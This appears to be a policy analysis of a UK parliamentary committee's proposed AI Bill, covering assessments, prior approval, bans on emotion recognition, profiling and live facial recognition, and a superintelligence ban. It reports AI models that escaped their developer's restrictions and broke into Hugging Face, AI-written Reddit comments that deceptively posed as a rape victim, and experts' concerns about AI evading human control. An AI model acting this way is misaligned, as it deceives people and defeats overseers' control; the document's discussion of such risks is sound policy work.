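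Assessments would matter more if companies faced consequences for doing them badly. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* recommends compulsory bias assessments for high-risk systems and a "reverse burden of proof" to help victims of algorithmic discrimination. A company that had to disprove discrimination would want good evidence that it had tested its system. Without such a rule, or a regulator that can reject poor assessments, it would often be easiest for a company to complete the form without changing its system.

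Overlapping rules could also add paperwork. BIICL's *The EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* warns that large AI providers in the EU may face overlapping and even conflicting duties, because a separate law requires due diligence on human rights and the environment. In Britain, data protection law already requires organisations to assess high-risk uses of personal data. The AI Bill could let one assessment satisfy both laws.

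### Prior approval and medicines

Requiring outside approval before a system reached the public would reduce reliance on companies' own judgement. British regulators mostly lack the power to refuse such approval. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office said that organisations had to consult the office about higher-risk uses of personal data, but that it had "no veto as such".

Baroness Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines because they also do enormous good, support many jobs and can cause serious damage. Before selling a new medicine in Britain, a company normally has to give the medicines regulator evidence from laboratory work and clinical trials. The regulator considers the medicine's quality, safety and effectiveness for a particular condition. It can refuse a licence, and it keeps watching for side effects after granting one.

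Andrew Breeze of Ofcom replied that the right comparison was still in dispute. He said AI might be more like electricity, a general-purpose technology that Britain mostly leaves to sector regulators. Stephenson added that "AI is not one thing", since it includes facial recognition tools and general models like ChatGPT.

The medicines comparison works best for a tool with one purpose. A regulator could ask whether a recruitment tool predicts job performance and treats groups fairly, much as a medicines regulator asks whether a drug works and is safe. Testing the tool might be easier than testing a drug, because the vendor can run thousands of old applications through it without affecting anyone. A foundation model is harder to approve because it has no single purpose. The regulator could check it for certain dangers, but that would not establish that it was suitable for choosing employees.

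AI products also change more often than medicines, whose ingredients stay largely the same. A vendor may update its software every week, and the foundation model's developer may replace the underlying model. Requiring approval for every change could leave employers stuck with versions that had known faults, but approving only the original version would soon leave the approval out of date. The medicines regulator asks companies to report minor changes and get permission for major ones. A similar rule for AI would need to define a major change clearly, which may be difficult when a small adjustment to a model can affect its results in unexpected ways.

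#### How long would approval take?

The medicines regulations allow 210 days for a licensing decision, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions. A similar delay would frustrate a recruitment firm, but it could harm patients if a hospital were waiting for software that detected more tumours.

The number of applications could be a bigger problem. Suppose firms sell 20,000 AI products in Britain and, as the Commission once estimated for the EU, 5% to 15% are high-risk. The regulator would have 1,000 to 3,000 products to assess. At 20 working days each, this would take about 90 to 270 full-time assessors a year, not counting updates.

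The committee's wording could multiply these figures. It wants approval before a high-risk system is "provided or deployed", which leaves unclear whether one approval would cover both. If a vendor and each of its 500 customers needed separate approval, one product could require 501 applications. Approving the product once and requiring each deployer to stay within the approved use would be much more manageable. Separate approval for each deployer might still make sense in prisons or policing, where local decisions about how to use a system can affect people's liberty.

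Open Rights Group (2026), a digital rights campaign, proposes reforms including authorisation of particular uses, sunset clauses and regular audits. A sunset clause would make permission expire after a fixed time, so the company would have to return with results from real use. This could allow a regulator to approve a promising system sooner, on limited evidence.

Approval seems workable if Parliament keeps the list of high-risk uses short and begins with the most serious. If the list covered every product that affects someone's rights in some way, the regulator would either have a long backlog or approve applications without examining them properly.

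### Could foreign developers ignore the law?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading AI models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". It is particularly worried about open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control after release.

British law can apply to companies with no office in Britain. Handley Gill pointed out that data protection law can cover foreign organisations and require them to appoint a UK representative, and that Ofcom can ask a court to block some online services. But enforcing such rules can take years. The Information Commissioner's Office fined Clearview AI, an American face-searching company, £7.5 million in 2022. The company appealed, and it took until October 2025 for a senior tribunal to rule that British data protection law could apply to what it had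 done.

Prior approval is more direct. If a British employer could not lawfully use an unapproved recruitment tool, a foreign vendor would have to cooperate or lose the sale, and regulators would only need to deal with the employer. This works less well when the British market matters little to the developer. Such a developer might withdraw its product from the UK instead of handing over its test results, which would leave British customers with fewer tools.

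It also works less well with open-weight models, because the original developer may not be selling anything. Locai took an open model from China and retrained it to remove censorship. Drayson said this had reduced the model's score on the company's own measure of censorship from 50% to 10%. So a British firm can correct at least some faults in a foreign model, but it would have to find them first, perhaps without the original training data or help from the model's developer. If the foreign developer did nothing, the British firm would have to do all the due diligence itself.

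## Which uses of AI would be banned?

The AI Bill would make some uses of AI illegal, however carefully a company had tested them. Rijo quotes the committee as recommending a ban on "subliminal techniques, emotional inference or inappropriate use of profiling or biometric data". The exact list would follow a public consultation. In a separate proposal, the committee would also ban developers from building very powerful systems that could escape human control.

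Taken literally, the ban on emotional inference could cover ordinary chatbots. The word "inappropriate" leaves most decisions about profiling and biometrics for later. The hardest of these decisions is about live facial recognition, which British police increasingly use. The committee is clearly worried about it, but its wording would not necessarily ban it.

### When is a use incompatible with human rights?

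The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to ban some uses of AI because they are "incompatible with human rights". Its news release does not explain how to distinguish these from uses that are merely risky, and the committee's report has only about a page on prohibitions, according to its contents list.

The European Convention could help decide which uses to ban. A few of its rights are absolute, including freedom from torture and the freedom to hold thoughts and beliefs. A state may interfere with privacy, free expression and free assembly if it has a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and the interference is necessary and proportionate. So AI that invades privacy does not automatically breach the Convention. The case for a ban is strongest when no safeguard could make a use acceptable, for example because the technology cannot do what it is supposed to do. If better rules would solve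 the problem, prior approval may be enough.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act contains the EU's list of banned uses. It is longer than the committee's and much more specific.

| Committee's wording | Closest bans in Article 5 | Main limits and exceptions | How the committee's wording differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal techniques | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Covers only techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | No harm threshold, but no mention of other manipulation |
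| Emotional inference | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allows medical and safety uses | Wider: any setting, with no exceptions |
| Inappropriate use of profiling | Social scoring; predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality | Allows AI that supports a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime | Vaguer |
| Inappropriate use of biometric data | Building face databases by indiscriminate scraping; deducing traits such as race or religion; live identification by police in public | Police may use live identification for listed purposes | Vaguer, and not limited to police |

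Article 5 also bans AI that exploits people's age, disability or poverty to cause them significant harm, and systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes. The committee's list includes neither. Leaving out deepfakes is odd, since they are one of the four harms in the committee's summary. But Parliament made it a crime in 2025 to create such an image of an adult without consent, so a ban in the AI Bill would mainly affect the companies that make the tools.

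### Subliminal techniques

Subliminal techniques are meant to influence people through something they cannot consciously perceive, such as an image that appears for a few hundredths of a second. British broadcasting rules already forbid them. The effects seem modest. In a 2006 experiment, the Dutch psychologist Johan Karremans and colleagues flashed the name of an iced tea brand on a screen too briefly for people to notice. The flashes made people more likely to choose that drink, but only if they were already thirsty.

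AI might find stronger techniques by testing thousands of variations and learning which ones work on each person. Well-documented cases of this are hard to find. The nearest recent example is an experiment in 2024 and 2025, in which University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum to see whether they would change people's minds. In some comments the AI posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. In others it used guesses about a user's age, gender and politics, based on their earlier posts.

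The comments were deceptive but not subliminal, because users could read every word. The committee's wording would probably not cover them. Article 5 might, but only if they distorted people's decisions and were likely to cause significant harm.

A ban on subliminal techniques is easy to defend in principle. People cannot consent to or resist an influence they cannot perceive, and the freedom to form one's own thoughts has no exceptions. But the ban would probably have little effect in practice unless it also covered other kinds of manipulation. It would then be hard to exclude ordinary advertising, much of which is personalised and meant to persuade.

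### Emotional inference

Emotion recognition software estimates how people feel from their faces, voices or other signals. Documents released in 2024 showed that Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, had used Amazon software at large stations to estimate passengers' ages, genders and emotions. According to the documents, the results could be used to measure satisfaction and increase advertising revenue. Network Rail later said it had stopped this kind of analysis.

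Employers have used similar tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Countermeasures* (2022) includes a case study on emotion recognition in hiring. HireVue, an American company, used to score job candidates partly on their facial movements in video interviews. In 2021 it announced that it had stopped because this added little to the assessment. The police may also adopt such tools. Computer Weekly reports that the Home Office considered whether its planned law on police biometrics should cover algorithms that look for behaviour associated with crime or for signs that someone is suicidal.

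#### Can software read emotions?

Most of this software learns from pictures or recordings that people have labelled "angry", "happy" and so on. It therefore learns what an expression looks like to an observer, which may not be what the person felt.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 studies in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) to see whether people in a given emotional state usually make the expected face, and whether that face reliably indicates that emotion. Neither was true often enough to judge an individual's emotions from their face. On average, people scowled less than 30% of the time when they were angry, and they also scowled for other reasons, such as concentrating.

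Suppose a company monitors 100 workers with software that treats a scowl as a sign of anger. Ten of the workers are angry, but only three of those ten scowl. Nine of the other 90 scowl because they are concentrating. The software will flag 12 people as angry, nine of them wrongly, and miss seven of the ten who are angry. Better cameras would not help, because the software has identified every scowl correctly.

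Some evidence supports the other side. Alan Cowen and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to look for 16 facial expressions in six million videos from 144 countries. They found that the links between expressions and situations, such as weddings or fireworks, were about 70% the same across 12 world regions. So expressions do carry information shared across cultures. But the study recorded what was happening in the videos, and nobody asked the people in them how they felt.

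Voices pose a similar problem. For a 2009 competition, research teams analysed recordings of 51 German children playing with a robot dog that sometimes disobeyed them. A combination of the best entries put the children's speech into the right one of five categories only 44% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Software has improved a lot since then. However, adult listeners had decided which category was right, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the software agreed with them.

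The errors may also affect some groups more than others. Lauren Rhue (2018) ran 400 photos of professional basketball players through two commercial systems. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to white players, and one rated Black players as angrier even when they smiled just as much. Both systems are now old, and nobody knows how the players felt, but equally broad smiles should not have produced different results.

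BABL AI's *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban* (2025) describes a report in which the Dutch data protection authority stressed that the reliability of emotion recognition is questionable. The evidence is good enough to reject using the technology to hire, discipline or arrest someone. It does not show that every use is worthless, since a weak indicator of emotion might still help a researcher studying large groups or a doctor who has other information.

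#### How wide should the ban be?

There is a strong argument that using emotion recognition to make decisions about individuals is incompatible with human rights. An employer cannot show that an invasion of privacy is necessary if the tool does not measure what it is supposed to. If the technology ever became reliable, the objection would instead be that employers or police could find out things that people had chosen to keep to themselves.

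The EU ban on emotion recognition is fairly narrow. It covers workplaces and education, and Biometric Update's *EPIC* notes exceptions for certain medical and safety reasons. The Act does not count pain or tiredness as emotions, so a company can still use a camera to detect when a lorry driver is drowsy. The ban applies only to biometric data such as faces and voices, so it does not cover software that looks for unhappiness in written messages. Outside workplaces and education, such as in shops, emotion recognition is legal but classed as high-risk.

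The committee's two words have none of these limits. A chatbot infers an emotion when it recognises from a user's messages that they may be suicidal, or when it apologises to a customer who seems annoyed. The committee seems very unlikely to want to ban either. The Tony Blair Institute's *Inferential biometrics* argues that an outright ban on emotion recognition might protect rights but would probably prevent beneficial innovation. The consultation could avoid much of this problem by proposing to ban only emotional inference from biometric data in decisions about jobs, education, policing and public services, with an exception for medicine. This ban would be wider than the EU's but would not cover these chatbots.

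### Profiling and predictive policing

Profiling means using data about people to evaluate them or predict what they will do. Banks, insurers and benefits officials do it, so banning all profiling would be impossible. The Joint Committee on Human Rights therefore has to say which kinds are inappropriate. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK warned the committee about social scoring, which he described as understanding someone "on the basis of their profile rather than evidence". The EU bans social scoring when it leads to treatment that is unjustified or unrelated to the setting the data came from, such as refusing someone a benefit because of their behaviour on social media.

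A Dutch case shows that a court can find a system incompatible with the Convention without banning profiling. The Dutch government's SyRI system linked data from several agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind it violated the right to private life, mainly because the system was not transparent enough for anyone to check. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, so a more open system might have been lawful.

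Predictive policing takes two main forms. One uses past crime records to predict where crime will happen, and the other predicts who will commit it. In a 2025 report, Amnesty International UK found that 32 British police forces had used the first kind and 11 had used the second. Both can repeat the bias in police records, as in the example of the two neighbourhoods. Ruiz Diaz told the committee that the police would have to change how they work and generate new data before a system could avoid repeating that bias.

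The evidence that these systems work is mixed. In a 2015 study, George Mohler and colleagues gave Los Angeles officers patrol maps made by either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random each day. Patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while those using the analyst's maps had no significant effect. Random assignment makes the study's design a good one, but several of the researchers had a financial interest in the company selling the software. Kent Police used the same company's product for about five years and dropped it in 2018. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 of the software's predictions for a town in New Jersey and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type.

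At least one British attempt to predict individuals' behaviour has gone worse. A project led by West Midlands Police built a model to identify people who would commit their first serious violence with a knife or gun. Its developers reported accuracy of up to 75%, then found a coding error and corrected the figure to below 20%. The force's ethics committee objected, and officers never used the model in live policing.

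Article 5 would ban a tool like this if it relied solely on profiling or personality traits. It does not ban predictions about places. It also allows AI to support an officer's assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective facts. A risk score that relied heavily on criminal records might therefore fall outside the ban, as might some tools for profiling prisoners.

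The committee could go further than the EU, but a police force cannot tell from the word "inappropriate" whether it may send more patrols to a street that an algorithm has picked. A ban backed by penalties has to be clearer. Under the Convention, a law that restricts people's rights must be clear enough for them to foresee the consequences.

### Databases and racial categories

Biometric data describes people's bodies or behaviour in ways that can identify them, such as fingerprints, faces and the way they walk. The EU bans companies from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or CCTV. The American company Clearview AI built its face search business this way. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company was still fighting its British fine, arguing that its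 technology does not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. A clear ban would at least avoid years of argument about whether data protection law covers the company.

The EU also bans using people's biometric data to deduce their race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. A 2018 test report by Huawei, which journalists published in 2020, described software that could alert the Chinese authorities when it recognised a Uyghur face. Such software is one of the strongest cases for prohibition. Its purpose is discriminatory, so greater accuracy would make it worse.

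### Live facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. The software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores the face's similarity to each picture on the list. If a score is above a chosen threshold, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more wanted people. London's Metropolitan Police says it immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match.

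After a crime, police can also run a picture from CCTV or a doorbell camera through a database, which is called retrospective facial recognition. A third kind lets officers photograph a person in the street and search for a match. Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised the Met in November for a trial in which 100 officers are using it.

#### How much do police use it?

Live facial recognition has spread quickly. In the year to September 2025, the Met's cameras scanned more than three million faces, which led to 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests, according to the force's annual report. Most of these deployments used vans, but the force has since put cameras on street furniture in Croydon, south London. According to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), more than 470,000 people passed them during a six-month pilot and police made 173 arrests, or about one for every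 2,700 people.

The Met planned to install permanent live facial recognition cameras on Oxford Street, one of London's busiest shopping streets, from December 2026 (Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026)). The government is also spending £11 million to triple the number of police vans with the technology in England and Wales. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes Home Office documents on using facial recognition beyond policing, for civil immigration enforcement.

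#### Does it make more mistakes with some groups?

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the Met's software for a 2023 report. About 400 volunteers of different ethnicities, ages and sexes walked past cameras among ordinary crowds. At a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, it wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000. Differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at that threshold or above, but at lower thresholds the system wrongly matched Black people significantly more often.

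This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the system treats everyone equally. At high thresholds there were very few false matches to compare, so the test could have missed a real difference. Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch told the committee that the trial was very small and that even a small error rate could affect tens of thousands of people if police used the technology constantly and nationwide.

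The Met's figures give some reason for concern. Only ten of its alerts in the year to September 2025 were false, but eight of those involved Black people. The force said the imbalance was not statistically significant. Black people make up roughly 13% of London's population, though probably more in some of the areas where the cameras were. Even if half the people passing the cameras had been Black and everyone had been equally likely to be misidentified, eight or more of the ten false alerts would have involved Black people only about one time in 18. Fair software could still have produced the imbalance if the watchlist contained a disproportionate number of Black people, because Black passers-by would then have had more potential lookalikes on it.

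A different algorithm, which police have used for retrospective searches of a national database, did much worse in results the laboratory published in December 2025. At one setting, it returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises a replacement from 2027 and says independent tests have proved it accurate and "without bias", but gives no error rates for it.

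These results suggest that discrimination is a reason to test each algorithm and regulate its settings, rather than to ban the technology.

#### What have the courts decided?

In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, and the force had not done enough to check the software for bias. But the court thought the scans of the claimant, Ed Bridges, had been proportionate.

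The second major case began near London Bridge in February 2024, when the Met's system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother. Officers questioned him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Carlo challenged the force's policy. In April 2026, the High Court dismissed their claim in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026).

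The judges found that the Met's newer policy controlled officers' discretion well enough. It allows the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations such as those at major events, or where intelligence suggests that a particular person will be present. Senior officers must consider whether each deployment is proportionate, including whether it might deter people from protesting. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that the claimants were set to appeal.

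The ruling does not settle whether live facial recognition is compatible with human rights. The claimants did not argue that it was unlawful in principle, that the policy was disproportionate, or that the Met had breached its equality duty. Page (2026) also says in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow approach left significant questions unanswered.

The Strasbourg court has gone further, but in an extreme case. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), Moscow police had used facial recognition to identify a man who staged a peaceful protest on the underground, and apparently to find and arrest him later. The court called this use "incompatible with the ideals and values of a democratic society", but did not say the same about using facial recognition to find a murder suspect. These cases support strict limits, particularly at protests, but not the claim that every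 use of the technology breaches the Convention.

#### The police case

The police argue that the cameras find dangerous people officers would otherwise miss. Those arrested in Croydon included suspects wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault. Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) quotes the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, warning that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals".

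The Home Office also says that the Met reported a 10.5% fall in crime in the Croydon area compared with the previous year, and a 21% fall in offences linked to violence against women and girls. These figures are weaker evidence than the arrests because they aren't compared with figures from similar areas without cameras, and the officers who accompanied the cameras might have deterred crime anyway. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. This may have protected people, but police did not arrest the other 79 people they stopped.

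The case for some use of facial recognition is still strong. It can compare a face with thousands of pictures, which no officer could do from memory. Finding someone wanted for rape clearly benefits possible victims, and most passers-by lose only a moment's privacy.

#### The case against

Campaigners object that this brief loss of privacy matters because police impose it on everyone. Carlo asked the Joint Committee on Human Rights to imagine an officer at Westminster station taking every passenger's fingerprint and promising to throw it away. She thought the speed of facial recognition made it more intrusive, because it lets police scan millions of people. tèmítópé lasade-anderson of the charity Glitch said that people walking down a street have no real way to opt out.

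Alex Pirlot de Corbion of Privacy International was most worried about the loss of anonymity. Ordinary CCTV records faces, but a system that can also identify them may discourage people from joining a protest or taking a particular route. This effect is hard to measure, and the witnesses gave no figures for it, but it means police could harm free assembly even if they identified everyone correctly. In 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned Pride marches.

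Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in the UK, warned that when the technology is used for immigration enforcement, errors in official records could cause it to flag people wrongly. Even perfect software would flag the wrong people if the watchlist were out of date.

Amnesty considers facial recognition used for mass surveillance "fundamentally incompatible with human rights". Ruiz Diaz left open whether some uses might not count as mass surveillance. This distinction is probably more useful than simply banning or allowing the technology, because a camera outside one building on the day police expect to find a kidnapper there is very different from a permanent network on every high street.

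#### The government's plans

The government wants to keep using live facial recognition and regulate it. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, promises a new law covering police and other public bodies. An independent watchdog would monitor compliance and could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The government also plans independent bias tests and codes of practice for police and private businesses such as shops.

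Police could use the cameras only when their intelligence led them to believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". This may not limit them much, because London has about nine million people and police could probably believe on any afternoon that some wanted people might be on Oxford Street.

In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans even though he thinks the technology conflicts "directly with fundamental human rights". He believes clear legislation and effective safeguards can reduce the risks. But he complained that the government had not explained how it would measure necessity and proportionality, or whether the watchdog would have enough resources. Ministers plan to put the main rules in a Police Reform Bill, which would cover England and Wales,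 according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

#### Would the committee's wording ban it?

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' proposal would not by itself ban scanning people's faces in public. Face scanning uses biometric data, but the committee would ban only "inappropriate" uses of such data and leave the details to the consultation. The committee does list scanning people's faces in public "without their consent" among the harms it heard about, which suggests it had the technology in mind, since police never ask for consent when they scan faces with cameras.

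If the police could keep using live facial recognition, it would presumably count as high-risk and need prior approval. That would be stricter than the government's system, because a regulator could refuse permission in advance instead of going to court after a force had broken the rules. Parliament would also have to make the AI Bill consistent with the Police Reform Bill, or one law might forbid what the other allowed.

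Copying Article 5 would be a compromise. Police in the EU may use live identification to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Their country must first pass a law allowing it, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. Under those rules, police could have used the Croydon cameras to look for the rape and kidnap suspects, but not for a shoplifter who had missed a court date.

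## Should Britain ban the building of superintelligent AI?

The committee's most far-reaching recommendation would ban companies from creating some AI systems. Rijo quotes the committee as wanting to prohibit "the development and provision of very powerful AI systems", such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which risk widespread and very serious harm. The committee counts "the capacity to evade effective human control" as part of that risk. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them, though experts dispute both definitions.

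There is a good case for forbidding anyone to build a system that nobody can control. But the committee's wording is too vague to define a criminal offence, and a British ban would do little by itself because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. A ban would be useful mainly as a step towards a treaty, and it might not lead to one.

### What would the committee prohibit?

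The committee's other proposed bans cover uses of AI. An employer could not use a language model to infer workers' emotions, for example, but a company could still build a model capable of doing so. The ban on very powerful systems would cover building them, so a company could break the law before anyone outside it had used its model.

A ban on building superintelligent AI would cover a gap in the committee's scheme, which requires approval only before someone provides or deploys a high-risk system. OpenAI was still testing the models that escaped and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Handley Gill also told the committee that AI can infringe human rights during its development.

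It is unclear whether the ban would cover all AGI. The committee names AGI and superintelligence as examples of very powerful systems "which risk causing" serious harm. This could mean that AGI would be legal if people could reliably control it, or that the committee thinks all AGI carries the risk. The first reading fits the grammar better. It is also easier to defend, because under the second a company could commit an offence by building a perfectly obedient system that did most office work as well as an average employee.

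The committee also does not say how large the risk must be or who would judge it, though the consultation it proposes could settle both questions.

### What did the experts say about losing control?

In December 2025, Sir Desmond Swayne asked two American professors to rate, from one to ten, how much superintelligence worried them as a threat to the right to life. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered "Eleven". Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, gave it a four or five but told the Joint Committee on Human Rights not to let that discourage it from "listening to the 11s".

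Yampolskiy said prediction markets put the arrival of roughly human-level AI between 2027 and 2030. Developers would then use it to build better AI, which would build better AI still. He compared the resulting gap between superintelligence and people to the one between people and squirrels. He also said no company had published a credible explanation of how it would keep control of a superintelligence. He wanted Britain to ban "unrestricted general superintelligence" at home and seek the same ban worldwide. Research could restart if someone found a way to control such systems indefinitely.

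Mollick doubted that superintelligence would arrive but said he had no way of measuring the risk. He expected AI to remain "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. Rather than a ban, he recommended a public body that follows the latest models closely and responds quickly to harm, because governments cannot predict most harms and may make them worse by trying.

He also gave the committee a reason to distrust forecasts. In 2022, leading forecasters put the chance of AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI insiders put it at 8%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in 2025. This shows that experts can badly underestimate how fast AI will improve, but it doesn't show that they underestimate its dangers.

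Iulian Serban of LawZero was closer to Yampolskiy than to Mollick about the danger. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that developers cannot predict what their models will do and that an arms race is pushing them to neglect safety, and he thought the consequences could be catastrophic. But he was closer to Mollick about the remedy, asking for independent audits and protection for whistleblowers rather than a ban. LawZero is building an advanced system, Scientist AI, which is supposed to understand the world without having goals of its own. If the project succeeded, a ban on all AGI might outlaw one of the more promising attempts to make AI safe.

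The evidence has become more worrying since these hearings. Before the Hugging Face break-in, a House of Lords Library briefing reported that experts agreed AI could not yet undermine human control, although some systems had begun to show a rudimentary ability to do so. The break-in showed that models could get past their developer's restrictions and attack another company. It is weaker evidence for the worst case, in which a system could also stop anyone from shutting it down.

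On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up their work. In the part of the letter reproduced in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the institute warned that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". It said it remained highly uncertain about this. The institute's staff test the most advanced models, so its warning deserves more weight than any score out of ten. But the warning does not include a probability of catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate one.

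### Alex Sobel's bill

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026, the day before the committee agreed its report. It is his own proposal, separate from the AI Bill that the committee wants. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted Sobel's bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

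ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not depend on how clever the system is. Anyone who built such a system intentionally or recklessly, or who intentionally ran one, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The court would also have to confiscate the model and normally order its destruction.

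The draft also covers three kinds of "precursor", which could help someone build superintelligence.

| Precursor | What it covers | What the draft would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI; ministers could add others | Make designated suppliers record who uses it, and all suppliers report suspected offences |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Require precautions, such as filtering training data, and make it a crime to improve these skills deliberately |
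| Accelerants | Getting AI to do much of the work of AI research with little human direction | Ban it, with the same penalties as for building superintelligence |

These rules would affect companies long before anyone was close to superintelligence. Suppose a British security firm sells an AI tool that breaks into clients' networks, with their permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The draft defines the hacking skill as the ability to gain unauthorised access, but a tool that can break in with permission can usually do so without it. If the firm deliberately made its tool much better at this, it would seem to commit the main offence, which carries a life sentence. It could not argue that it meant to protect its clients, because the draft rules out any defence based on intended benefits. Prosecutors might never bring such a case, but the firm would have to rely on them not to.

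The ban on automated AI research is better targeted. It would not apply if a person specified or approved the system's goals and methods before each important stage, so AI companies could keep using AI in their research. But they would have to slow down enough for people to make the main decisions.

### The letter to the Prime Minister and the government's reply

More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham on 11 September, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, but made up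 only about one in twenty members of the two Houses. In July, Sobel had counted over 125 parliamentarians who supported ControlAI's less specific call for binding rules on the most powerful AI.

The government had already said that a ban was not the "right approach". Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. Parliament scheduled the second reading, normally a bill's first full debate, for 13 November. But this bill was introduced under the Ten Minute Rule, and such bills go behind others in the queue and often get no debate.

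When the House of Lords debated an international moratorium in January, Liz Lloyd, a junior technology minister, argued that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a world leader in developing and using AI (Hersey, 2026). That is a reasonable answer to cyberattacks, since better AI can help defend computer networks. But being the first country to build superintelligence would not make Britain safer if nobody can control it.

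On 30 November Burnham called for international agreement that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails he wants the G20 to discuss, covering control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial uses. He now shares much of Sobel's aim, but none of the guardrails would ban the building of superintelligent AI.

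### Does the right to life require a ban?

Article 2 of the European Convention requires states to take reasonable steps to protect people's lives, including from dangers that private companies create. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the Strasbourg court considered a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people. An expert report had warned the authorities about the danger two years earlier. The court found that Turkey had violated the right to life, and said that states must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities.

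The British government has been warned about AI, but its situation differs from that of the Turkish authorities, who knew that methane explodes and could have installed a system to vent it. Experts disagree about whether superintelligence will ever exist. The Strasbourg court also usually lets states choose how to protect life. Article 2 therefore gives Parliament a good reason to regulate the most powerful AI, but a court would be unlikely to rule that it required a ban.

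The number of lives at stake is a better argument. Britain has about 69 million people, so a 1% chance of everyone dying means 690,000 deaths on average. Someone like Mollick can therefore reasonably take superintelligence seriously while doubting that it will arrive. However, nobody can show that the chance is 1% rather than 0.01%, which would reduce the figure to 6,900.

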